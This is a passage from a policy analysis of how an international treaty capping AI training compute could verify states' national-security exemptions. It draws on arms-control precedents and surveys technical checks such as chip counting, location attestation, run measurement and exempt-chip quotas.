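### The case for letting states judge themselves

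Governments have serious reasons to resist outside review. Judges who misjudge a threat will not bear the consequences, which for the state may include an attack. A government may also have secret intelligence that it cannot show a court. Russia told the WTO panel that any review of its security decisions would interfere in a sovereign state's affairs. Even the panel agreed that members should generally define their own essential security interests, because threats depend on a state's circumstances and perceptions.

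A self-judging clause can also persuade a state to join an agreement it would otherwise refuse. In 2018, the United States and Russia both argued that no panel should rule on Russia's national-security claim. If they took the same position on compute, insisting that a court review such claims might prevent an agreement.

States did not often abuse GATT's clause before 2018. The panel in the Russian case found that they had mostly invoked it during armed conflict or acute crises. But trade has a check on abuse, because a new tariff is public and the injured country can retaliate. A false claim that computing is military may stay hidden, and by the time anyone discovers it, the claimant may have a model that its partners lack. Restraint in trade disputes is therefore weak evidence that states would show restraint over compute.

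Outside review has not always restrained powerful states. ICJ rulings are binding, but the court cannot enforce them, and both Iran and the United States have ignored its decisions, as TRT World notes. *Letter dated 4 October 2018 from the Secretary-General* (Guterres, 2018) passed the order on Iranian sanctions to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. A ruling can still make a false claim more politically damaging and give other countries a legal reason to respond. But a major power that openly ignores a ruling may encourage others to do the same.

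Courts are also slow. Ukraine requested talks with Russia in September 2016, and the WTO panel issued its report, *Russia* (2019), more than two and a half years later. The whaling case took almost four years, and the oil platforms case took 11. In the time Ukraine's complaint took, the 100,000 exempt chips in the earlier example could complete about 32 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

### Which tests could a technical body apply within weeks?

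A technical body with access to the claimant's plans could work faster than a court, but it could not use all of these tests. It would be badly placed to decide whether a government was acting in good faith, and it would have to wait too long to judge a programme by its results. In the whaling case, the judges expected most of the research findings only after the first six years. An army might put a model into service sooner, but it could keep the deployment secret.

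The quickest test would be to check each claim against an agreed list of permitted uses. Inspectors could decide within days whether a state had declared a listed use and supplied the required details. They could also reject projects that were implausible in outline, such as a navy's request for a model to recommend films. Most false claims would be harder to detect, so this test could remove only the crudest ones.

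Comparing the size of a project with its stated purpose would be more useful. Suppose a defence ministry says it needs 5×10^24 FLOP to train a model on intercepted messages, and reserves 100,000 exempt chips for a year. At the rate used earlier, the chips would finish the run in about 35 hours. Over the year they could do roughly 250 times as much work, a mismatch inspectors could see without reading the messages.

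The ministry might reply that it needed the other chips for experiments, failed runs and later versions of the model. That could be true, and inspectors would need some technical judgement to decide how many extra chips were reasonable. But they could ask for figures, as the ICJ did with Japan's sample sizes, and reject an allowance that the ministry couldn't explain. If the ministry submitted its plan before starting, a few weeks might be enough to review it.

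Inspectors could then compare the plan with actual use every month. In 2012–13 Japan caught only 12% of the minke whales it said it needed. If a ministry used 12% of its exempt chips for the declared project, the agreement could require it to justify the rest or return them to the limited category. This check would depend on reliable records of how the chips were used.

The Whaling Commission's experience shows that a review body needs power as well as speed. Japan submitted a new whaling plan two months before a 2005 meeting of the commission's Scientific Committee. Sixty-three scientists criticised the plan's aims and methods, and refused to join the review because the committee had not finished assessing the previous programme. But the committee could only advise. *The laws of whaling*, from the Australian Antarctic Division, explains that the decision to issue permits belonged to Japan,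 which went ahead. Australia was a party to the later court case, but the committee's limited powers are not in dispute. A technical body for compute would need the power to suspend an exemption while it investigated, or its advice might arrive after the run had finished.

The agreement would also have to settle what happens when a state refuses to explain its claim. The WTO panel excused Russia's vague account because public evidence of the conflict supplied the missing details. The ICJ counted missing explanations against Japan. Military training runs leave little public evidence, so a technical body that followed the WTO panel would often have nothing to examine. If it followed the ICJ, a claimant that withheld its figures would lose the extra compute until it supplied them. A dishonest claimant could still invent figures to support its claim, and inspectors could detect this only by comparing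 the figures with evidence from the chips.

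## What would inspectors need to see, and what would it reveal?

Inspectors would have to look inside military computing sites to test a ministry's figures against evidence from its chips. How much they need to see and what else they would learn depend on the technology. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, compare technologies on two properties. Distinguishability, which SALT II's rule on bombers tested, is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. Integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is also widely used, a close look exposes secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

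### Why some technologies escape limits

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Several changed type over time, so the comparison has 29 cases.

| Military and civilian versions | Uses | Cases | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970, early satellites | Agreements on both |
| Easy to tell apart | Many | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Agreements on many, with limited inspection or none |
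| Hard to tell apart | Few | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Agreements on some, usually narrow or with close inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Many | 5 | Drones, cyber weapons, space systems after 1970 | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, with serious verification problems |

An agreement can become possible when military and civilian technology become easier to tell apart, as happened with rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so the Americans wanted to inspect both military and space sites, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit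 missiles.

By contrast, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union had developed spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair or wreck it, and armies and businesses had begun to depend on satellites for many kinds of work. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle banned as a weapon, and the Americans could not work out how to prove that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures from inspection could create "an unacceptable risk".

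Five cases are too few to support a firm generalisation, and politics also hurt the satellite talks, which coincided with the end of détente. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the talks had stalled over verification well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Their comparison also excludes components such as microprocessors, so AI chips are not among the 24 technologies. They say including components would have made their result look stronger, because no agreement limits components, but that states often had little reason to want such an agreement.

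Vaynman and Volpe expected that attempts to control AI would face "insurmountable challenges". They thought any sign of a system's military use would be hidden in its code, and that states would refuse to disclose the code because so many of their other systems relied on similar technology. They suggested regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, although the other parties could then respond only after the harm had occurred.

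A compute limit is easier to verify than a limit on military software, because large clusters of chips are physical and conspicuous. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) places them somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology in ease of verification, and notes that the same cluster may serve companies, intelligence agencies and the army.

The distinguishability of compute therefore depends on what the inspectors have to establish. They can tell a building with 100,000 AI chips from a warehouse fairly easily. If the agreement exempts military runs, they also have to tell a military run from a commercial one on the same chips, where distinguishability is very low. Integration is high in both cases. A limit without exemptions would resemble the agreements on warships or nuclear material in some respects, but an exemption based on purpose puts compute in the same group as drones and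 cyber weapons.

### How much should evidence change a suspicion?

Evidence about a label is useful only if it is more likely when the label is false than when it is true, or the reverse. The likelihood ratio measures this as the probability of the evidence if the label is false, divided by its probability if the label is true. Multiplying the earlier odds that the label is false by this ratio gives the new odds.

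Suppose a state's partners think there is a 10% chance that its "national security" label for a site is false. Inspectors then confirm that the site has 50,000 chips and has trained a large language model. If a real defence project would be just as likely to have those chips and that model, the partners' estimate should stay at 10%, however accurate the inspection was.

Suppose a company later starts selling a product that seems to run on the exempt model, and that this would happen in 45% of cases with a false label and 5% of cases with a true one. The product is nine times as likely to appear if the label is false, so its appearance raises the suspicion from 10% to 50%. A second, independent piece of evidence with the same ratio would raise it to 90%. If no such product appeared, the suspicion would fall only to about 6%, because 55% of cases with a false label would not lead to one either.

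These percentages are invented, and real partners would argue about all of them, but the calculation separates a check's accuracy from its relevance to the label. Technical research on AI verification has mostly focused on improving accuracy.

Six kinds of check could provide evidence about an exempt run.

| Check | Evidence about size | Evidence about purpose | Secret at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
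| Counting chips | The most a state could train | None | Military computing capacity and its growth |
| Confirming location and connections | How many chips could share one run | Little | Where the sites are and how they are laid out |
| Telling training from inference | Whether a run is taking place | Some, if the state declared only inference | When military systems are busy |
| Measuring a run | The number of operations | Some, if the size does not fit the stated need | How capable the model is likely to be |
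| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether the declared figures are true | Some, through the training data | Data, code and the model itself |
| Following the finished model | None | Potentially strong | Where the military uses its models |

### Counting chips

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, compare their serial numbers with the owner's list and leave cameras to show whether anyone removes chips. Scher and Thiergart think states could begin such inspections immediately, because this requires access but no new technology. New chips are even easier to track, because only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and only one, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

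Chips that already exist are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. Using permits, company documents and satellite images, Epoch located the data centres that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million were attributed to China as a whole, and about 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners.

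Epoch was looking only for large facilities and had no right to enter them, so governments with inspectors could do better. But the gap is large compared with the amounts that matter. The exempt tenth in the earlier example is 100,000 chips, or 0.5% of the world total. Satellites may also miss small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. If the amount of compute needed for a violation keeps falling, they expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other checks do.

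The IAEA's practice is a precedent for keeping such counts confidential. States give it an itemised list of the nuclear material at each facility, with its type, form, quantity and location, and it does not publish the list. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers a similar inventory of chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment, but rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand one.

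Keeping a military's chip inventory confidential would hide it from the public but not from the inspectors. A rival's inspector could compare successive lists to work out how fast the military was adding chips and how often they failed. Daley warns that even patterns of availability and outages could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. In return, the other parties would learn the maximum amount of computing that a false label could hide, but not whether the label was false.

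### Confirming location and connections

Once inspectors have counted the chips, they need to know that the chips stay put. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check this remotely. Servers around the world send signals to a chip, which uses a secret key to prove its identity when it answers. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer.

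An owner who extracts a chip's key can have another device answer in its place, so the method needs chips that resist tampering by a government. One clear advantage for military sites is that the method may reveal only a chip's general location, so an army could confirm that its chips were still in the country without saying which base they were on.

Connections matter because a large training run needs many chips working together. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how quickly data can pass between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry the text that people send to a finished model and the text it returns, but it is too slow for the gradients, the corrections to a model's parameters that chips constantly exchange during training. Scher and Thiergart expect states could do this with minor changes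 to existing equipment and without anyone reading the code.

Developers are also learning to train models across distant sites with less traffic between them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues cautiously assume that this will soon work with little loss of efficiency, so small data centres will need checks as well as large ones. That would bring more military sites into the agreement.

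Where chips are located is weak evidence of what they are used for. Chips on an air base are somewhat more likely to be doing military work than chips in a commercial data centre, but armies rent commercial computing, and a state could disguise a company's run as military work by putting it on a base.

### Telling training from inference

Training and inference usually produce different patterns of network traffic and power use, so inspectors might be able to tell them apart using instruments outside the chips. They could record the patterns that known jobs produce, then compare them with the site's normal activity. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone would be enough against a government trying to disguise its work, but think that temporary access to the code could make the comparison feasible.

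Researchers are trying to verify compliance with less access. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of six workshop papers describes one method that detects training without reading everything on a chip. Another approach is to supply exempt users with chips that can only run finished models. Some companies already sell chips specialised for inference, but MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work cautions that a determined state might still train models on them. A reliable inference-only chip would have to be designed to prevent training.

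Evidence of training helps inspectors judge the label on exempt chips only if the state has made a claim that training would contradict. If a ministry says its exempt chips only run an existing model to translate documents, a month-long training run would be strong evidence against that claim. If the ministry says it is training a translation model, the same evidence would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, because inspectors would expect to see training whether or not the claim was true.

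Even a record of when chips are training models and when they are running them could be sensitive. An intelligence agency might run its models far more during a crisis, and a rival that saw the increase could infer that the agency was preparing for something.

### Measuring a run's size

Inspectors can estimate a run's size, as in the earlier examples, from the number of chips, how long they ran and their useful speed. The first two are fairly easy to check. Useful speed depends on the program, so the estimate is more accurate when instruments record what the chips did.

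*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three technical sources of such records. Security features inside the chips can log their activity. Network taps can copy the data that passes between chips. Analogue sensors can measure power use, which inspectors compare with what they would expect from the declared work. The sensors are the easiest to add to existing chips, but they are less precise. A 5% error across the 900,000 non-exempt chips in the earlier example could hide the work of 45,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 64 days.

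A network tap can record a computation without immediately revealing it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing taps on every wire that carries information into or out of a cluster. Each tap calculates a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but can't feasibly be used to reconstruct them. The auditor keeps the hashes and, months later, can demand that the owner send the original data to a separate secure facility for analysis. If the data don't match the hash, the owner has altered them.

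This could largely solve the delay problem that inspectors had in Iran, because the owner would have to commit to a record before knowing what the inspectors would ask about. But a hash proves only that the data are unchanged, and somebody still has to analyse them. Cankaya and colleagues also exclude hidden clusters from their method, since nobody can tap a cluster they don't know about.

A more ambitious design attaches a secure "guarantee processor" to each AI chip. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it could count operations without double-counting, record hashes of the training data, and prove that the chip had not done certain kinds of work. If someone broke into it, it would erase its secrets, if necessary by blowing its own fuses. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing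 chips.

In 2025 Baker and colleagues warned that many of these technologies did not yet exist or had never faced a serious attack, and that a state could probably get around the technical checks until research advanced substantially. Work since then has mostly produced designs. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (June 2026), Cankaya proposes details for a complete system, partly to find out where other researchers disagree.

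These methods would also make a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP easier to check than the MIRI ceiling of 10^24. Baker and colleagues designed theirs for work that takes thousands of chips several months. At the rate used earlier, 5,000 chips running for 90 days would perform about 1.6×10^25 FLOP, or 16 times the MIRI ceiling. A state could break that ceiling with a run too small for some instruments to distinguish from measurement error.

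The number of operations is one of the better clues to a model's ability, so a state that proved its military run was below an agreed figure would also tell its rivals roughly how good the model could be.

### Re-running samples of declared work

A ministry could declare a small run and use the remaining time for a larger one. To prevent this, inspectors can repeat part of the declared work. The developer regularly saves snapshots of the model during training, so inspectors can start from one snapshot, use the same data and code, and check that they reach the next one.

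Suppose that a run of 5×10^24 FLOP has 1,000 segments between snapshots, and that inspectors choose 30 at random. If 10% of the segments are false, the inspectors have about a 4% chance of missing all the false ones. If 1% are false, that chance rises to about 74%. Random sampling is therefore much better at catching large lies than small ones. Rerunning the 30 segments would take much less compute than the original run, and 1,000 trusted chips could do it in a little over four days.

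Comparing the results is hard because different chips round numbers differently and the small differences accumulate, so two runs of the same training procedure can produce different files. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that nobody can verify a trained model by recomputing it and comparing hashes. It suggests separating the steps that can be reproduced exactly, such as preparing the data, from the training itself. Inspectors can check the exact steps with hashes, but for the training they would need evidence that the developer followed the agreed procedure. The paper says that the most promising ways to provide that evidence do not yet exist at the scale of frontier training.

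Researchers have designed methods that tolerate small differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps. The checker takes four steps:

1. It loads the saved model into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that is meant to hide its contents from the machine's owner.
2. It checks that the saved files match the hashes recorded during training.
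3. It repeats the calculation and rejects the block if the output differs from the recorded one by more than a set tolerance.
4. It repeats the corrections to the model and checks those as well.

*OVIG* (2026) covers cases where the developer and the checker use different hardware. It defines the set of results an honest developer could have produced and tests whether the recorded result falls within that set. Both methods cover adjusting an existing model, which takes far less compute than training a large one from scratch. *OVIG* also leaves out attacks on the optimiser state, the running record that determines how each correction is applied. Inference may be easier to check, since a paper in MIRI's 2026 summary shows that inspectors can reproduce it exactly.

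Re-running the training reveals more than any other technical check, because whoever does it needs the training data, the code and the snapshots. If the model was trained on intercepted messages, they would need those messages. The re-run would therefore have to take place somewhere that neither side could use to steal this material.

Even a perfect result proves that the state did the computation it declared, but not that the label is true. The state could declare the whole computation truthfully and lie only about who wanted it.

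### Following the finished model

Evidence about what happens to a model after training is more likely to contradict its label. For example, if a ministry says that a model is for the army and a company later sells it, the sale would cast doubt on the ministry's claim.

The most direct approach is to keep the model file where inspectors can account for it. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to stop the file from leaving a data centre, and close monitoring there. A military would find this restrictive, since it may want copies on ships, at bases abroad and on isolated networks. It would also have to tell the inspectors about each copy it moved.

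Inspectors could instead examine the civilian products. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to show that a particular model produced a particular answer. As the model runs, each layer produces intermediate numbers, and the company commits to a record of them. The checker tests whether the record fits the declared model. The method assumes that a different model giving a substantially different answer would also leave a detectably different record. A company could use this to show that its chatbot runs on a model it trained within the limit, without handing over the exempt model for comparison.

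But this would show only which model the company uses, not where that model got its abilities. A company might distil a smaller model from the exempt one and then prove that it runs the smaller model. Modifying the exempt file would also change its hash. Inspectors would need the earlier checks to investigate how the smaller model was trained, including whether its training data contained answers from a military system.

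This evidence also arrives late. Daley observes that a regime that detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Late evidence may be the best available for judging a label, but by then the state will already have the model.

### Does anything in the computation mark it as military?

During the Cold War, inspectors could sometimes use physical differences to distinguish even very similar weapons. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one.

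A training run seems to have no equivalent of a warhead that would identify it as military. Multiplying two tables of numbers takes the same operations whether the numbers represent shopping habits or radar signals. Power use, network traffic and the number of operations depend on the model's size and design, and armies and companies use the same designs. Tests of the finished model don't help much either, because a commercial model that is good at finding faults in software can also find them in an enemy's software.

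Training data are the most likely exception. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement might define limits on specialised military models by their training data, for example by restricting data about weapons. They add that small models, which their methods do not necessarily cover, may be enough for many narrow military tasks. To verify an exemption, inspectors would instead check whether a supposedly military training run contained enough military data.

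Suppose inspectors find no military data. That might be true of 90% of falsely labelled runs, but also of 60% of genuine ones, because an army can start with a general-purpose model trained on public text and add its own data later, using much less compute. Finding none would then be 1.5 times as likely if the label were false, which would raise the estimated chance of a false label from 10% to only about 14%.

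A state that knows about the test can also defeat it easily. It could add some old satellite images to a commercial dataset, and the model would be just as useful to the company. Once most cheats do this, inspectors learn almost nothing from finding military data. The test would work better if the agreement required most of the data to be military, since that would probably make the model less useful commercially. But this rule would also exclude many models that armies want.

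People can provide better evidence of a model's purpose than machines can. Baker and colleagues describe three sources that depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These need little new technology, and a single engineer who had seen a plan to sell the model could provide stronger evidence than any power meter. However, Baker and colleagues are unsure how effective these sources would be, because that depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Only a few people may need to know that a commercial model has been falsely labelled as national-security work, since the engineers could train it without learning who would eventually use it.

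### Transparency against security

In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, but Washington asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so both governments needed inspections, but inspectors could also spy. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Daley uses this episode to introduce Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument about why arms control is so rare. They argue that states will accept a limit only if they can see enough to trust each other, but letting a rival see that much may expose weaknesses it could exploit in a war.

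Daley thinks that monitoring compute could show a rival how quickly a state can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how its best laboratory organises training. Advances in AI would make the problem worse, so an inspected state has to consider both what its rival can infer from the data today and what the rival might infer from stored copies with better AI in ten years.

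He describes a vicious circle. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its partners uncertain. Domestic opponents of the agreement then cite the uncertainty and demand stricter verification, which increases the fear of spying. Better instruments may not break this circle, because they can make inspections more revealing as well as more accurate.

Exemptions make the conflict between inspection and secrecy worse. A commercial data centre holds mostly commercial secrets, and a company may accept some risk of exposing them in return for permission to operate. A state exempts a site by claiming that the work there is too sensitive to limit, so it has the strongest reason to refuse entry to the sites its partners most want to inspect.

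Vaynman and Volpe argue that nuclear inspections were easier to accept because nuclear technology has few uses. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but their concern was limited to nuclear technology. An inspector with access to a military AI cluster might learn about tanks and aircraft, whereas a reactor reveals little about either.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic than Vaynman and Volpe. He concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on large-scale AI development would be no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. His conclusion depends on secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on an early inspection system that states could expand later. He disagrees with Vaynman and Volpe mainly about whether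 technology can allow close inspection without disclosure, which would make high integration matter much less.

Politics as well as technology would determine how much verification is enough. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which shows that politicians decided how much doubt to accept. Opponents of a test ban stressed that a country could muffle a nuclear test by exploding the device in a large underground cavity, while supporters stressed how difficult this would be. Inspectors can help estimate the likelihood ratio, but governments bring their own initial suspicions and decide how suspicious they must be before they act.

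### Separating the signal from the secret

Managed access is the oldest way of handling this conflict. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how, for two decades, American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. They did not need to see inside anything smaller. At an exempt data centre, the host could let inspectors count racks and trace cables but cover the screens and keep inspectors away from the data. This would help them verify the data centre's size because, as at the factory, they could do their check without seeing everything inside.

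The parties would also have to agree on what prompts a visit. Under a proposal published by Uppsala University (2026), unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically. This is meant to avoid relying on challenge inspections, which governments rarely demand when the suspect has a powerful ally. An unexpectedly large run at an exempt site would trigger an inspection, but a commercial run of the declared size would not.

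Human inspectors also remember what they see. Lawfare points out that engineers can write a program that keeps and transmits only what the task requires, and that both sides can read the program beforehand. It reports a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected one another's code and then ran it on data that none of them wanted to reveal. The demonstration shows that the procedure works, but the participants were not military rivals, so it does not show whether the procedure would withstand an attack by a government.

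Rivals would need to trust the hardware as well as the code. Harack and colleagues propose a "mutually verified data center" that would analyse secret data without releasing them. Both sides would inspect it. They assume that militaries will use AI for sensitive work and that a treaty may have to cover it. They judge that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI inside weapons, where they expect verification to remain limited.

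Building a facility that the United States and China both trust would be difficult because either might suspect the other of hiding something in its chips. Cankaya's design tries to avoid this problem by having each side re-run the sampled work on computers it trusts, then comparing the results under agreed controls. The data still have to be in both places, so the controls would need to stop the checking side from copying them.

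A narrow attestation, which is a signed answer to one question, such as whether a run stayed below 10^24 FLOP, reveals less. Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on a similar problem for decades, because an inspector who measures a warhead closely enough to confirm that it is genuine may learn how to build one. In template verification, inspectors compare a warhead with one they already accept as genuine, using an information barrier that collects the sensitive data but keeps them from the inspectors. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) explains that the detailed measurements contain so much information that it is hard to prove that none of it is secret. Both sides also have to be sure that the barrier's electronics work as claimed. The paper's method is designed to avoid recording the detailed measurements at all.

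Frequent attestations about compute can leak sensitive information. A ministry reveals very little by stating once a year that no exempt run exceeded the ceiling, but hourly reports on whether a chip is training show when each project started, how long it took and when it failed. An agreement would therefore have to limit how often inspectors could ask, as well as what they could ask about.

Daley's requirement, which he calls "filterability", is that the signal showing compliance must be separable from the secret, and that the inspected state must be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He wants the technical body to test how much leaks when inspectors repeat their questions or combine the answers with other data. He cites recent work on "minimal disclosure" that demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leakage in six limited verification tasks. The result is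 encouraging, but Daley cautions that it doesn't establish that a whole inspection system could resist a state, and that no safeguard can control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

It is much easier to imagine inspectors verifying a training run's size without seeing other details than verifying its purpose that way. A sealed device can compare the number of operations with a ceiling. Template verification works for warheads because the parties can agree on a genuine one to compare others with, but no genuine "military training run" could serve as a template for checking the purpose of the rest.

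Zero-knowledge proofs have a similar difficulty. They convince a checker that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else, but the checker needs a definite test of whether it is true. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers claims that depend on outside judgement, such as whether an employee is medically fit for work, which a doctor must decide. A claim that a model serves national security also depends on outside judgement. Even if a sealed system could apply an expert's judgement to a ministry's secret files, the United States and China would first have to agree on the expert.

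## Which forms of exemption could be verified?

Inspectors can measure a training run's size much better than its purpose, so an exemption is easier to verify if it depends on an amount of compute or a location than if it depends on what the work is for. A workable exemption must also limit what a state could gain by lying and be acceptable to governments.

| Design | What inspectors must check | What a false label would gain | Why a state might refuse |
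|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption, but different inspections at sensitive sites | That military chips do no prohibited training | Less foreign access, but no extra compute | Its army must obey the ceiling |
| Fixed quota of exempt chips | The number of exempt chips, and that the state hides no others | At most the work the quota can do | It rules out very large military runs |
| Exemption for inference only | That exempt chips train no large models | Hidden training, or material for training elsewhere | Its army depends on models trained within the limit |
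| Exemption with controls on transfers | Every route by which a model's abilities could reach a company | A large military model, and a commercial one if the controls fail | Its army must account for every copy |
| Right to withdraw instead of an exemption | That the state obeys the limit during the notice period | Freedom from the limit, but in public and after a delay | It must leave the whole agreement to run one project |
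| Limit on military AI only | That no civilian run is really for the army | Use of the whole civilian sector's chips | Inspectors go straight to its most secret sites |
| Limit on civilian AI only | That no military run is really for a company | Use of the whole military sector's chips | Its rivals' armies have no limit |

### The same ceiling with different inspections

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues does not exempt military work from its ceiling, but Article VII changes how inspectors check sensitive sites. States would normally have to accept continuous monitoring of every declared cluster. Under paragraph 5, the technical body would vary its methods according to how likely a cluster is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. More sensitive sites "might" have more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during their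 visits.

Scher and colleagues expect some armies and intelligence agencies to want no monitoring, including at large clusters that have nothing to do with AI. Their proposal would still require proof that those clusters do no dangerous AI work. It leaves the details to talks between the technical body, the members of its Executive Council (at first only the United States and China) and the agencies concerned. They admit that treating sites differently could weaken the agreement if other states think the different treatment is unfair.

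A state that falsely called a commercial data centre sensitive would gain little, because the ceiling would still apply there. Paragraph 3 also discourages secrecy. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance about a group of chips, the owner must switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Iran, by contrast, received its sanctions relief even though the evidence contradicted its account of Parchin.

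The protection for military secrets is narrow because it applies to checks on how chips are used (Article VII) but not to the approval of training runs (Article IV). A defence ministry that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would still have to show inspectors all its code and data. Article X also requires the technical body to give everything it receives to the United States and China, unfiltered. China would therefore receive any data the instruments collected at an American intelligence site.

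Enforcement is weakest against the United States and China, because each can veto the technical body's decisions, probably including an order to switch off its own chips. Once the Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection, the host must grant access within 24 hours, compared with up to 24 days under the Iran deal. But the Council can call for one only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own site. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence and treat the refusal as a warning.

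An army might also object to the equipment. Some of the on-chip devices that Scher and colleagues list would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely. Both countries would have to agree before the Council used them, but a general might reasonably fear that a rival would find a way to trigger them unilaterally in a war.

### A fixed quota of exempt chips

Under a quota, each state could place a set number of chips at declared sites and use them as it liked. Inspectors would count those chips, make sure nobody added more, and monitor the rest of the state's stock. They would not have to judge any project's purpose, much as chemical weapons inspectors check how much nerve agent a country has in total without assessing each experiment.

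To set the quota, the parties would decide the minimum time a prohibited run on exempt chips should take, then divide the ceiling by the computation one chip can do in that time. At the rate used earlier, a minimum of one year gives the quotas in the first row below. Even the larger quota would cut the 100,000 exempt chips in the earlier example by 92%.

| Assumption | Quota under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP | Quota under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP |
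|---|---|---|
| A prohibited run takes one year | 79 chips | 7,900 chips |
| It takes one year at MIRI's faster rate of 10^15 operations a second | 32 chips | 3,200 chips |
| It takes two years | 40 chips | 4,000 chips |
| It takes one year, after three years of progress in algorithms | 3 chips | 290 chips |

The last row assumes that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year. If it does, the parties would have to cut the quota regularly or restrict research into better algorithms. They would also have to count exempt chips in H100-equivalents, since otherwise a state could replace them with faster ones.

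Allies could defeat the quota by pooling their chips. Finke assumes an agreement between China and the members of NATO. If NATO's 32 members each pooled 7,900 exempt chips, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 11 days. China, with only one quota, would need a year. Pooling would be harder across distant sites, but Harack and colleagues assume that training across such sites will soon lose little efficiency. The agreement would need a single quota for each alliance, or a ban on connecting exempt sites.

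A quota of 7,900 chips would still leave an army with useful capacity. The army could train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, at 3×10^24 FLOP, in about 11 days. It could also run finished models for many people. If three million people, roughly the number the Pentagon's GenAI.mil is meant to serve, each used 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a day, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 2×10^11 operations for each token. Even if the chips worked at a tenth of the speed assumed for training, about 1,700 of them could serve all three million people. If each person used ten times as much, perhaps by running AI agents on long tasks, the army would need about 17,000 chips, more than twice its quota.

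With 79 chips, the army could serve about 136,000 people at the lower level of use. It could train only small models, since even a run of 10^22 FLOP would occupy every chip for almost four days. That many chips might be enough for an intelligence unit that wants to keep a few projects secret, but not for armed forces that want to run most of their AI on exempt chips.

Neither quota would satisfy a government that wants its army to have a more powerful model than the agreement allows. Quotas do much more to address a government's fear of exposing secrets than its fear of falling behind.

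The larger quota would also be easier to verify. A year-long run on 7,900 chips is large enough for the methods Baker and colleagues describe, but one on 79 chips is not. A state could double the smaller quota by hiding another 79 chips, which might never attract attention. To double the larger quota, it would have to hide another 7,900, close to the size of site that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find.

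### Exempting inference

An agreement could instead let armies run finished models without limit while keeping large military training runs under the ceiling. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is not being used for dangerous work. Article VII would let the technical body restrict exempt chips to inference by slowing the connections between them or by limiting their speed or numerical precision.

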